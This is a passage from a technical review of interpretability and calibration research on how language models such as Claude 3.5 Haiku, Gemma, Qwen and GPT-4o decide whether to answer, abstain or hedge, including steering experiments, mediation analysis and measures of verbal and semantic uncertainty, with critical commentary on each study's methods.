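At +5×, both the unknown-name and "can't answer" groups fell to 10% or less, about as low as for Jordan. The reply no longer opened with an apology, and it described Batson as a researcher in areas like computer science, but it still declined to name a paper. A measure based only on the first word would have missed this abstention. The table above uses such a measure, though for a one-word answer the first word is usually the whole answer.

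When the researchers asked the same question about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active and inhibited the unknown-name and "can't answer" features. Suppressing the known-answer group at −5× and −10× increased the activity of both groups it inhibits, and eventually Haiku declined to answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name, wrongly took this as a sign that it could name one of his papers, and made a plausible guess.

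This is the study's best example of how familiarity could cause a hallucination, because the error occurred without any editing. But it is only one question, and two details complicate the explanation.

The known-answer signal was very weak on the unedited Karpathy question, where none of the three groups was above 16% of its reference level. For Batkin, the known-answer group was at 28%, yet Haiku declined to answer. If these percentages are comparable, the strength of the known-answer group can't by itself explain why Haiku answered about Karpathy but not about Batkin. Features specific to Karpathy may have inhibited the "can't answer" group directly, as the Jordan features did. The questions also differed in wording and in the kind of answer they asked for.

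Haiku also knew at least one of Karpathy's papers. One of the replies that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* prints for this question begins with the false attribution, then corrects it and names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy co-wrote. The model may have failed to retrieve this title in time for the first sentence, while a more famous one from the same field was easier to retrieve. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes misfires as cases where Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That doesn't fit Karpathy, since the model knew his field and at least one of his papers.

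When Haiku finally declined, its reply included a question about which papers or domain the user meant and a statement that Karpathy had written many influential papers. The edit therefore left the model's recognition of Karpathy intact but made it less likely to name a paper. This supports the view that the known-answer features lie between recognising a name and deciding to answer, rather than merely duplicating the recognition signal.

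### Not knowing in character

An example in the August 2025 issue of *Circuits Updates*, the informal research notes of Anthropic's interpretability team, suggests that the features that lead to abstention depend on the character the model is playing as well as on what it knows. Isaac Kauvar told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. When it was told it was a graduate student, or given no role, it correctly answered 3√3.

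Kauvar traced the preschool reply with an attribution graph. Together, the words "preschool" and "student" activated features for young children and then features for playing a child, and these raised the activation of "I don't know" features. Steering with just one of the child-related features at 3× on every token of the prompt made the model answer "I'm 5 years old!" when asked its age. It would normally say it is Claude, an AI.

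A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" also fed into this pathway. It was active for the square root of 27 with both the preschool and graduate-student characters, but the graduate-student character didn't decline. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschool character answered. When Kauvar strengthened the feature on that question, the preschool character became more likely to decline. The decision in this example seems to depend on both the difficulty of the problem and the character's supposed ability.

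The team presents such notes as preliminary, and this one relies on a single graph and does not report how often the model declined. It also does not establish that the "I don't know" features are the same as the "can't answer" features from March. But Haiku had learned the square root of 27 in both cases, and only the role changed, so features that become more active with the role are better described as tracking whether the character should claim not to know. A researcher who used them to detect missing knowledge would get a false alarm.

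The difficulty feature is more likely to reflect the problem itself, since it stayed active when the character changed. But its activity doesn't mean the answer is unknown, because the graduate student solved the problem while the feature was active. Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own circuit, and consider it unclear whether Haiku has any deeper awareness of what it knows or only guesses from how familiar the entities in a question are.

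### Whether other models decline by default

Since Haiku guessed freely outside the chat format, its default probably comes from fine-tuning, and developers fine-tune their models differently. Kazei (2026) argues in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that Qwen3-1.7B has the opposite default. Of 784 factual questions, it answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused 147, all about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts and got about two-thirds of them wrong.

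Kazei then searched an SAE with 32,768 latents for ones that separated refusals from wrong answers. One latent was active on every refusal and promoted the word "As", which Qwen usually uses to begin a refusal ("As of my knowledge cutoff"). No comparable latent marked wrong answers. Kazei concludes that Qwen tries to answer unless something triggers abstention, and that the trigger is apparently a sign that the question is about recent events.

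Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the recent-event questions that it failed to answer correctly, and Kazei groups it with Claude as a model that declines by default. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for Qwen, because nearly all of those questions mention a year. Llama could instead answer by default and decline when a question contains a recent date, since how often a model declines doesn't show which response is its default.

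Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a pattern in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that seems to contradict the default-abstention account. They measured each model's leaning just before its reply as

Δ = (highest logit of any answering token) − (highest logit of any abstaining token)

and worked out how much each attention head and feed-forward block contributed to it. Components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that promote abstention came later and were often too weak to reverse the result. On average, Δ favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

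However, this method would probably miss a default like Haiku's. Nguyen and colleagues selected components whose contributions differed between answerable and unanswerable questions, which gave them no reason to select a component that pushed equally hard toward abstention on every question. Their questions also involved missing context and problems without a definite answer more than unfamiliar names. The results therefore don't rule out a default push toward abstention, even in the models they studied.

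One of their findings resembles the Haiku results, where raising the known-answer group was effective but raising the unknown-name group was not. They found that amplifying the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated abstention on answerable questions, while amplifying the abstaining components even a thousandfold barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions the models answered.

### Jordan's features in a base model

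In a small 2026 test, a researcher tried a related edit on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The researcher used transcoders to find 4,697 features that were active on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not on the same sentence about Michael Batkin. The unedited model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8% for Jordan and 3.4% for Batkin. Its top prediction for Batkin was golf, at 12.1%. The researcher then activated the Jordan features on the Batkin prompt.

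| Strength of Jordan features | "Basketball" for Batkin | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | "golf" |
| 1× | 8.7% | "golf" |
| 2× | 12.5% | "basketball" |
| 5× | 1.6% | "course" |
| 10× | 0.6% | "course" |

The useful range is narrow, and even the best setting left "basketball" far less likely than it was for Jordan. By 5×, the top prediction was no longer a sport. Haiku tolerated larger nominal multipliers, but those edits changed much more selective groups of features, so the multipliers aren't comparable.

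The researcher also looked for a general familiarity circuit by finding 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented names. Ablating them lowered the probability of "basketball" for Jordan by 1.8%. Ablating random sets of 535 features, about five times as many, lowered it by an average of 7.0%, so the effects per feature were similar. Ablating all 4,697 Jordan features lowered the probability by about 30 points, as did ablating the same number of random features.

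These results provide little evidence about Haiku's circuit, because a base model has no learned tendency to decline that the known-answer features could switch off. Gemma already guessed golf for Batkin before the edit, so the test could show that the edit changed the guess, but not that it turned an abstention into a guess.

The boost may also have supplied the answer. Features that are active for Jordan and not for Batkin presumably include ones for basketball, Chicago and professional sport, as well as any that register a familiar name. Adding them could raise the probability of "basketball" even if the model still treated Batkin's name as unfamiliar. Boosting features from another famous person, such as a tennis player, would help to separate the two effects, because an edit that transferred only recognition should not favour that person's sport. The Haiku edits are better evidence on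 this point. Raising the known-answer features there made the model say that Batkin played chess, so the edit led it to guess without transferring the fact that Jordan played basketball.

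## Steering confidence in an answer in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

The features that researchers steered in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku respond mostly to a name or topic, which a model can recognise without knowing the fact it is asked for. The model's confidence in a particular answer might be a better guide to whether it should reply.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models use this kind of confidence to decide when to abstain. They used multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single number, so the probability it gives each number directly measures how strongly it favours that answer.

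### Four phases

The questions came from SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions with short answers, and Gemma 3 12B wrote three wrong options for each. For example, the options for who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". Sugeno is correct, and a model could rule out "Golden Gate" without knowing anything about the award.

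In Phase 1, the model had to pick one of the four options. The researchers turned its logits z into *calibrated confidence*:

Cᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

They chose τ on 1,000 separate questions so that answers with a confidence of 70% would be right 70% of the time, as nearly as possible. For Gemma 3 27B, τ was 5.1, which corrects for heavy overconfidence. If there were only two options and the favourite led by 5 logits, its raw probability would be 99%, and dividing the logits by τ would lower it to 73%. The researchers also measured *verbal confidence* by showing the model its own answer in a separate prompt and asking it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

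Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt stated that some questions might have no correct answer and told the model to choose option 5 if no answer was clearly correct. Every question did have a correct answer. Phase 3 added steering to this set-up, and Phase 4 told the model to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a stated threshold.

In all four models tested (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B), low confidence in Phase 1 predicted abstention in Phase 2. For Gemma, the fitted rule was

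P(abstain) = σ(2.69 − 5.57C − 0.84D)

where σ is the logistic function, C is the Phase 1 confidence in the chosen answer, and D is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right. On a question of average difficulty, the predicted chance of abstaining is about 61% at a confidence of 0.3 and 23% at 0.6. In GPT-4o, confidence had roughly ten times the effect of difficulty, question topic or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text.

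However, abstaining did not make the models much more accurate. GPT-4o gave 637 right and 363 wrong answers in Phase 1, and 300 right and 134 wrong in Phase 2. Abstaining removed more than half of its right answers and raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from 63.7% to 69.1%. Gemma's accuracy rose only from 55.1% to 57.1%, based on the published counts (the paper prints 60.5%). One reason is that Gemma's confidence only weakly predicts correctness (AUROC 0.63), so even a model that abstained strictly according to it would withhold many right answers.

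### A vector from 50 correct answers

For the steering experiment, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could edit. They measured the model's preference for answering over abstaining as a margin:

m = (highest confidence among the four real options) − (confidence in abstaining)

The researchers kept only questions that Gemma had answered correctly in Phase 2, so that the steering vector would not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They picked 25 questions from each end of the ranking by margin, with the four answer numbers about equally common in each group. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average residual vectors at the last token of the prompt. They scaled it to 3% of the length of the residual vector and multiplied it by a strength of up to 2 in either direction.

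They then steered Gemma on 500 other questions, one layer at a time. The effect was largest around the middle of the model. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest push toward low confidence raised this rate to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

These edits are much smaller than those Ferrando and colleagues used to make Gemma 2 abstain. Even at the strongest setting, the added vector was 6% as long as the residual vector, compared with about 200% in the earlier study. Each unit of strength moved the margin by about 0.11, so the full range from −2 to 2 moved it by about 0.44, less than the 0.50 difference between the high-margin and low-margin groups without steering. This shift is within the normal variation between questions, but that doesn't establish that the edited residual vectors resemble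 those the model produces without steering.

The researchers compared steering with no steering, but not with adding random vectors of the same length. General damage to the model is still an unlikely explanation for the effect, because damage would tend to move abstention the same way whether they added or subtracted the vector. A random-vector control would show how specific the effect is to this vector.

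### What happened to right and wrong answers

Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% under low-confidence steering to 53.7% under high-confidence steering. Kumaran and colleagues call this a small trade-off, but the number of answers also changed greatly. Multiplying accuracy by the share of questions answered gives the results per 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
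|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest push toward low confidence | 19.8 | 13.7 | 66.5 |
| No steering (all 1,000 questions) | 41.6 | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| Strongest push toward high confidence | 49.9 | 43.1 | 7.0 |

Between the two extremes, right answers rise from about 20 to 50 and wrong ones from about 14 to 43, so about half of the roughly 60 extra answers are wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the two extremes score almost the same, at 6.1 and 6.8. If a wrong answer loses two points, they score −7.6 and −36.3.

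The vector did little to help Gemma choose which questions to decline. Compared with no steering, steering toward low confidence removed about 52% of the right answers and 56% of the wrong ones. In signal-detection terms, it mainly shifted the criterion, the level of confidence Gemma needs to answer. Assuming Gemma would choose the same options under both extremes, moving from high to low confidence withholds 60% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones, a d′ of only about 0.2.

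This is some of the best evidence that a small edit can control abstention. It does not show that the vector represents knowledge, because a direction for general caution, or for choosing option 5, could produce the same pattern.

### Confidence or a preference for option 5

To find out how steering worked, Kumaran and colleagues used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. They considered whether steering changes the model's confidence or the policy that turns a given level of confidence into a decision.

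Their measure of the confidence route was

M₁ = (change in highest real-option confidence) − (change in abstain confidence)

For the policy route, they fitted two curves, one with steering and one without, that predict abstention from the highest confidence in any real option. M₂ is the gap between the curves at a given question's confidence level.

Kumaran and colleagues then estimated the indirect effect through each route by multiplying two regression coefficients. One unit of steering strength raised M₁ by 0.11, and one unit of M₁ lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15, for an indirect effect of about −0.55. The indirect effect through policy was −0.22. Dividing by the total effect of −0.82 gives 67.1% through confidence and 26.2% through policy. A direct effect of −0.32 also remains, and the three effects add up to more than the total, so the percentages are not shares of a whole.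 They note that this can happen in logistic regression.

The larger problem is that M₁ nearly contains the outcome. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained whenever abstaining had a higher probability than every real option. If m is the margin before steering, the margin afterwards is

m′ = m + M₁

and the model abstains when m′ is below zero. Calibration doesn't affect this, since it never changes the order of the options. For a question with a known starting margin, M₁ therefore settles whether the model abstains. Any edit that changes abstention has to change M₁, whatever happens to the model's confidence in the real answers.

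Suppose the real options have probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and abstaining (option 5) has 0.20. An edit triples only the weight of abstaining. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, abstaining has 0.43 and the best real option has 0.29. The model now abstains, and M₁ is −0.34. The analysis would record a large loss of confidence, although the best real option is still twice as likely as the next one. Because rescaling lowers the probabilities of the real options when the weight of abstaining rises, the strong negative correlation that the researchers found between changes in real-option and abstain confidence (r = −0.89) is partly automatic.

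The steering vector has a related problem, because the abstain option (option 5) helped to define the margin. Abstain confidence averaged 0.12 in the high-margin group and 0.27 in the low-margin group, so the vector could partly encode a preference for option 5. It probably also encodes confidence in the real answers, because confidence in the best real answer is still about 0.73 in the high group and 0.40 in the low group after removing the abstain option and rescaling the group averages. The experiment cannot show which of the two changed the decision.

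The researchers added question difficulty to the mediation analysis, but this does not solve the problem. They could have rescaled the steered probabilities over the four real options and checked whether steering still changed confidence among them. They rescaled this way to compare Phases 1 and 2, but the mediation analysis uses probabilities that include the abstain option.

### Confidence before the model could abstain

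The best evidence against the circularity objection comes from Phase 1, where the model could not abstain, so a preference for option 5 cannot have affected its confidence. Phase 1 confidence still predicted Phase 2 abstention in every model. Adding verbal confidence to calibrated confidence also improved the prediction, even though verbal confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

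In Phase 1, linear probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before the answer explained 58% of the variation in calibrated confidence and 39% in verbal confidence. At the last token of the question, before the options appeared, probes could predict neither. The signal therefore depends on how the model processes the candidate answers, unlike signals that already exist at the end of a name.

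The same activations still predicted later abstention after the researchers controlled for both confidence measures, with an AUROC of 0.77. Controlling for the full distribution over the four options lowered this only to 0.75. The extra information was apparently not hidden knowledge of the right answer, because a probe for correctness predicted abstention no better than chance after the researchers controlled for confidence. Kumaran and colleagues leave open what the remaining signal represents.

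These results make it likely that Gemma's abstentions depend partly on a state that exists before it has the option to abstain. But the results are correlational, and the steering experiment used a vector from Phase 2. A better causal test would be to build the vector from Phase 1 activations and apply it in Phase 2.

Phase 4 provides a different kind of intervention. The prompt named a threshold T between 0 and 100 and told the model to abstain if its confidence was lower. Higher thresholds produced more abstention, and Phase 1 confidence remained a strong predictor. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain was approximately

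T = 1.80C − 97.6

with C in percent. At a confidence of 80%, this threshold is 46%. GPT-4o would therefore abstain half the time on answers that should have passed easily. Gemma mostly ignored the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the threshold changes the model's policy and leaves its confidence essentially unchanged. Phase 4 cannot establish the claim about confidence, because the confidence values came from Phase 1, before the model had seen a threshold.

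### When the extra option causes abstention

Offering a model a way to abstain can change how it treats a question. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) added "Unknown" as a third choice to true/false logic problems whose correct answer was always true or false. Across three models and two datasets, models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

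Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean" or "Triangular", had a similar effect. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra option triggers abstention regardless of its meaning. In one reply, however, the model wrote that it could not determine the answer and was choosing "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. This looks more like a reasonable guess about the option's purpose than a blind reaction to a third option.

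When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had declined. The researchers conclude that the models could have answered these problems, but guessing alone would get 50% right. If a model knew a fraction k of the answers and guessed the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k is about 0.32. On this simple assumption, the models knew about a third of the answers they withheld and had reason to be uncertain about the others.

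The effect was also much weaker in the format Kumaran and colleagues used. On four-option questions, the models chose "Unknown" between 0.2% and 7.4% of the time. Easy questions don't fully explain these low rates. Before the change, GPT-5.4-nano correctly answered just 50.6% of the questions in LogiQA, a reasoning test, and afterwards it chose "Unknown" on 5.6% of them. Gemma had similar accuracy on SimpleQA but abstained on 27%. A fifth option therefore probably explains little of Gemma's abstention. Likelier causes are the warning in Gemma's prompt, differences between the models, and differences between factual and logical questions.

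### Standing by an answer

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separated answering from abstaining. The model first chose an answer and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstention. A later prompt showed the model the question and its answer, and asked it to choose between giving the answer to a user (A) and abstaining (B). The confidence ratings could then be compared with both the correctness of the answer and the model's choice to give it or abstain.

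The wording of the later prompt mattered a great deal. The standard version included the earlier warning that some questions have no correct answer, and a neutral version omitted it. The table gives SimpleQA abstention rates separately for right and wrong answers.

| Model | With warning: right / wrong | Without warning: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.2% / 75.1% | 39.9% / 54.0% |
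| Gemma 4 31B | 14.1% / 16.9% | 2.1% / 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.1% / 84.6% | 28.3% / 45.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.8% / 13.1% | 7.7% / 15.3% |

Removing the warning cut GPT-4o's overall abstention rate from 72.2% to 34.6%. This reduced d′ only from 0.63 to 0.46, while the criterion rose from −0.70 to 0.34, so the warning mainly lowered GPT-4o's threshold for abstaining. The prompt format also affected abstention. With the warning in both prompts, Gemma 3 abstained on 68% of questions when it chose whether to abstain after answering, and on 27% when abstaining was a fifth option beside the answers.

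Kumaran defines a *decision–truth gap* to measure what a confidence signal tracks:

gap = AUROC for predicting abstention − AUROC for predicting correctness

In Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, verbal confidence predicted abstention at 0.80 but correctness at only 0.53. Calibrated confidence predicted both about equally well, at 0.64 and 0.66. Across eight combinations of model and question set, the gap between predicting abstention and predicting correctness ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 for labelled verbal confidence and had a median of 0.02 for calibrated confidence. In four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, verbal confidence had this gap in 15 of 16 combinations.

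A gap of this kind could appear even if verbal confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever it estimates its chance of being right at below 50%, that estimate will predict abstention perfectly, however badly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore used a regression to remove the part of verbal confidence that calibrated confidence could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

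Kumaran argues that if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the leftover part would be noise and would predict neither outcome. This is true if the noise affects only the confidence rating. But the model may make the same error when it rates an answer and when it decides whether to stand by it. If it overrates a wrong answer by 20 points both times, the error will predict the decision but not whether the answer is correct. In Kumaran's formal version, verbal confidence is a truth signal plus a second term, and the model abstains when the sum is low. The arithmetic is the same whether the second term is a separate tendency to commit or an error in judging correctness.

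### The decision and correctness inside the model

Kumaran also probed Gemma 4's activations at the token immediately after its answer, a position that *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* had found helps Gemma 3 produce its confidence rating. A linear probe at layer 38 predicted the later decision to commit or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while the best probe for correctness reached about 0.66. Results for Gemma 3 were similar, at 0.95 and 0.64.

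Much of the information about the decision appeared only once the model had an answer. At the last token of the question, the decision probe reached 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53. A familiar name or topic might explain some of the 0.68, but it could hardly explain the rise to 0.94.

The directions of the two probes were almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.01. This isn't very surprising, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine very close to zero. Whether Gemma 4 abstained was nearly unrelated to whether its answer was right, since it abstained on 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones. A direction that predicts abstention therefore has little reason to point toward correctness. The result reflects Gemma 4's poor selectivity in its internal representations, but it doesn't show that the two directions would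 also be nearly orthogonal in a more selective model.

Gemma 4's states formed two clusters along the decision probe's direction. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, close to the abstention rate of 15.3%. Kumaran interprets this as a nearly yes-or-no signal that exists before the model has the choice to abstain. But a probe fitted to 2,000 examples in so many dimensions can separate its own training examples almost perfectly, so the clusters are convincing only if they also appear in examples the probe has not seen.

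The neutral prompt gives another reason for doubt. Gemma 4 abstained on 15.3% of its answers with the warning and 3.3% without it, although the state after the answer is the same in both cases, so that state can't have fixed the decision in advance. More likely, the state ranks answers by how readily the model will keep them, and the later prompt sets the cutoff. Consistent with this, verbal confidence predicted abstention even better under the neutral prompt, at 0.94.

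### Steering the part specific to verbal confidence

To test whether this state influences the decision, Kumaran built two steering vectors from Gemma 4's activations just after its answers. The first was the difference between the average activations for the 100 answers with the highest verbal confidence and the 100 with the lowest. The second used calibrated confidence instead. The cosine between the vectors was 0.35 to 0.48 at layers 31 to 40, so their directions were only partly similar.

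Kumaran then subtracted the part of the verbal vector that pointed along the calibrated one. This removed 12–23% of the verbal vector's squared length and left a vector, v⊥, at right angles to the calibrated one. Kumaran did not attempt this experiment in Gemma 3, where the cosine between the two vectors was about 0.80, because the leftover part would be harder to interpret.

The edit added v⊥ at the last token of the later prompt, where the model chooses between A and B. The added vector was 12% as long as the residual vector, twice the maximum in the Gemma 3 experiment. Kumaran tested the edit at one layer at a time on 200 questions not used to build the vectors, and compared the results with those of the unsteered model on the same questions.

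Steering Gemma 4 toward low verbal confidence raised abstention above its baseline of about 15% of questions. Steering toward high confidence lowered abstention by less, which is understandable given the low baseline. Steering along the part of calibrated confidence orthogonal to verbal confidence also changed abstention. Kumaran plots the steered rates but doesn't state them in the text. With 200 questions, the standard error for a rate near 15% is about 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment could detect large changes much more reliably than small ones.

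This design addresses much of the circularity objection to the Gemma 3 experiment. The vectors came from states that preceded the point where the model was given an option to abstain, so they could not directly encode a preference for that option. The finding is therefore better evidence that something in the model's assessment of its answer can affect whether it abstains.

The controls are less convincing on specificity. Kumaran reports no control with a random direction of the same length, and chose the smallest steering strength that reliably changed behaviour. This control matters because even random directions raised abstention in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. The comparison with the calibrated vector doesn't replace it, because both vectors had an effect. Removing the overlap also guarantees only that v⊥ is at right angles to one estimated direction, so v⊥ may still carry information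 about evidence strength that calibrated confidence doesn't capture.

Kumaran measured how often the model abstained, but not whether the new abstentions replaced wrong answers. The experiment therefore identifies a cause of abstention but doesn't show that this cause is knowledge.

### Readiness to commit

Kumaran proposes that verbal confidence mostly expresses *readiness to commit*, the model's tendency to stand by an answer it has given. A signal of knowledge should be higher when the model has the right answer, and strengthening it artificially should not make the model more likely to be right. A signal of readiness to commit only has to predict whether the model will stand by its answer, so it could reflect how fluent the answer sounds or how cautious fine-tuning has made the model on a certain kind of question.

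This is a serious alternative to the view that abstention depends on knowledge. It explains why the Gemma 3 vector could remove most of the model's answers while hardly improving the accuracy of the rest, and why activations predict Gemma 4's decision to answer or abstain much better than they predict whether its answer is correct. It also differs from familiarity, because most of the signal appears only after the model has considered or chosen an answer.

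But readiness to commit can be related to knowledge. Every model in Kumaran's study abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. The difference was large for GPT-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which abstained on 29.2% of its wrong answers and 3.3% of its right ones on the difficult multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro (a d′ of about 1.3). Its verbal confidence predicted its decision to answer or abstain at 0.96 and correctness at 0.77. In that model, readiness to commit seems to depend on a fairly good estimate of correctness, whereas in Gemma 4 on SimpleQA it hardly does.

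A less radical interpretation of the Gemma results is that the model tries to estimate whether it is right but does so badly. To help distinguish this from readiness to commit, researchers could tell the model before it answers that a mistake would be either harmless or have serious consequences, then read the signal just after the answer. For the same answer, an estimate of correctness should stay the same whatever the stakes, while readiness to commit should fall as the stakes rise. The existing experiments don't settle this question because they introduced the warning or the threshold too late to affect the Phase 1 signal.

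## Steering hedged wording

In the Gemma experiments, the model could only answer or abstain. In free text it can also hedge, which can lose far fewer right answers than abstaining. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence separates right from wrong about as well as current methods allow (an AUROC of 0.71). To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Hedging keeps those answers and still warns the reader, provided that the model hedges mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. There is good evidence that edits can make a model sound more doubtful, but much less evidence that they add doubt mainly to those answers.

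### How doubtful an answer sounds

The simplest measure of hedging counts words such as "perhaps" and "maybe". Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama 2 models, without asking them to hedge, in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*. The count identified about half of a set of unanswerable questions. It barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.69 for a measure of how much repeated answers disagree.

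Newer studies ask a second language model how certain a reply sounds. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define *verbal uncertainty* from the listener's side:

VU = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

Here C is the question, U the reply and P the claim the reply makes. If a model is asked for the 29th largest city in England, the reply "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" leaves a listener less convinced than "Bournemouth" does. In practice, the judge scores each reply's decisiveness from 0 to 1, and VU is 1 minus that score. The judge's instructions include sample scores: 0.8 for an answer with "I think", 0.6 for one that opens with "I'm not really sure about this" and adds "may be", and 0 for "I don't know". Hedging and abstention therefore share one scale, with abstention at the least decisive end.

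These judges agree well with people on short answers, with a correlation of 0.884 in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). But people don't agree closely on what hedging words mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites experiments in which "possible" stood for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. A small change in an average decisiveness score may therefore mean nothing to a particular reader.

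### One false answer, three replies

Suppose someone asks a model which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East River. The answer is the Harlem River, but the model's best guess is the Bronx River. It can state that guess flatly ("The Bronx River"), hedge it ("I'm not certain, but possibly the Bronx River") or withhold it ("I don't know").

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced SimpleQA, grade replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A false answer is incorrect even with a hedge. They also suggest giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −p for an incorrect one. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test with 6,000 questions, set p to 1. Other researchers compare the wording with the model's own confidence, as in *MetaFaith* (2025):

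F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |dec(Aₙ) − conf(Aₙ)|

where dec is the decisiveness of each claim Aₙ in the reply and conf is how consistently the model would make that claim if asked again. The table assumes a confidence of 0.3 in the Bronx River and a decisiveness of 1 for the flat reply and 0.4 for the hedged one.

| Measure | Stated flatly | Hedged | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way grade | incorrect | incorrect | not attempted |
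| Points, with a penalty of 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Abstention, if caveats count | no | yes | yes |
| Hallucination, if any false answer counts | yes | yes | no |
| Hallucination, if only confident ones count | yes | no | no |
| Match with the model's confidence | 0.3 | 0.9 | no claim to score |

The choice of scoring rule can change whether an edit counts as an improvement. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and gives false answers to the other 50 without hedging. An edit that withholds 20 of the false answers raises its score from 0 to 20 points, while one that hedges the same 20 leaves it at 0. If only confident errors count as hallucinations, both edits cut them from 50 to 30. Grading rules also differ on replies that list several guesses. Wei and colleagues' original rules mark a reply as incorrect if it names both the right footballer and a wrong one, whereas *SimpleQA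 Verified* (2025) treats listing several guesses as not attempting the question.

Yona and colleagues argue for counting only confident errors, because a reader can treat a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis to check. That seems reasonable for a single answer, but if this count is the only measure, useless edits can look like improvements. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and hedges 50 answers, of which 30 are wrong. Hedged answers are then wrong 60% of the time and unhedged ones 20% of the time, so a reader can use the hedges to decide which answers to check. An edit that makes the model hedge all 100 answers cuts confident hallucinations from 10 to 0, but all 40 false claims remain. The reader also can no longer tell which answers to check, because the hedges don't vary with the model's own uncertainty about each answer, as honest hedges must.

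### Disagreement among sampled answers

To measure that uncertainty, Ji and colleagues used *semantic uncertainty*, the extent to which a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. They sampled ten answers, grouped those that meant the same thing and calculated the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B when McDonald's sold 1 million burgers, the answers fell into groups of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, which gives 1.42. The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or about 2.30, when no two agree.

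The grouping makes mistakes. The McDonald's group of three contained the years 1954 and 1955, which contradict each other. The printed samples for the winner of the 2013 Grand National all name the right horse, Auroras Encore, but disagree about details such as the jockey, and the entropy was 1.83. A model can also be consistently wrong. Asked for a third divided by a half, Llama kept answering 6 instead of two-thirds, with an entropy of 0. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compares wording with the model's confidence, not with the facts, so by its standard, stating this error without hedging would be perfectly faithful.

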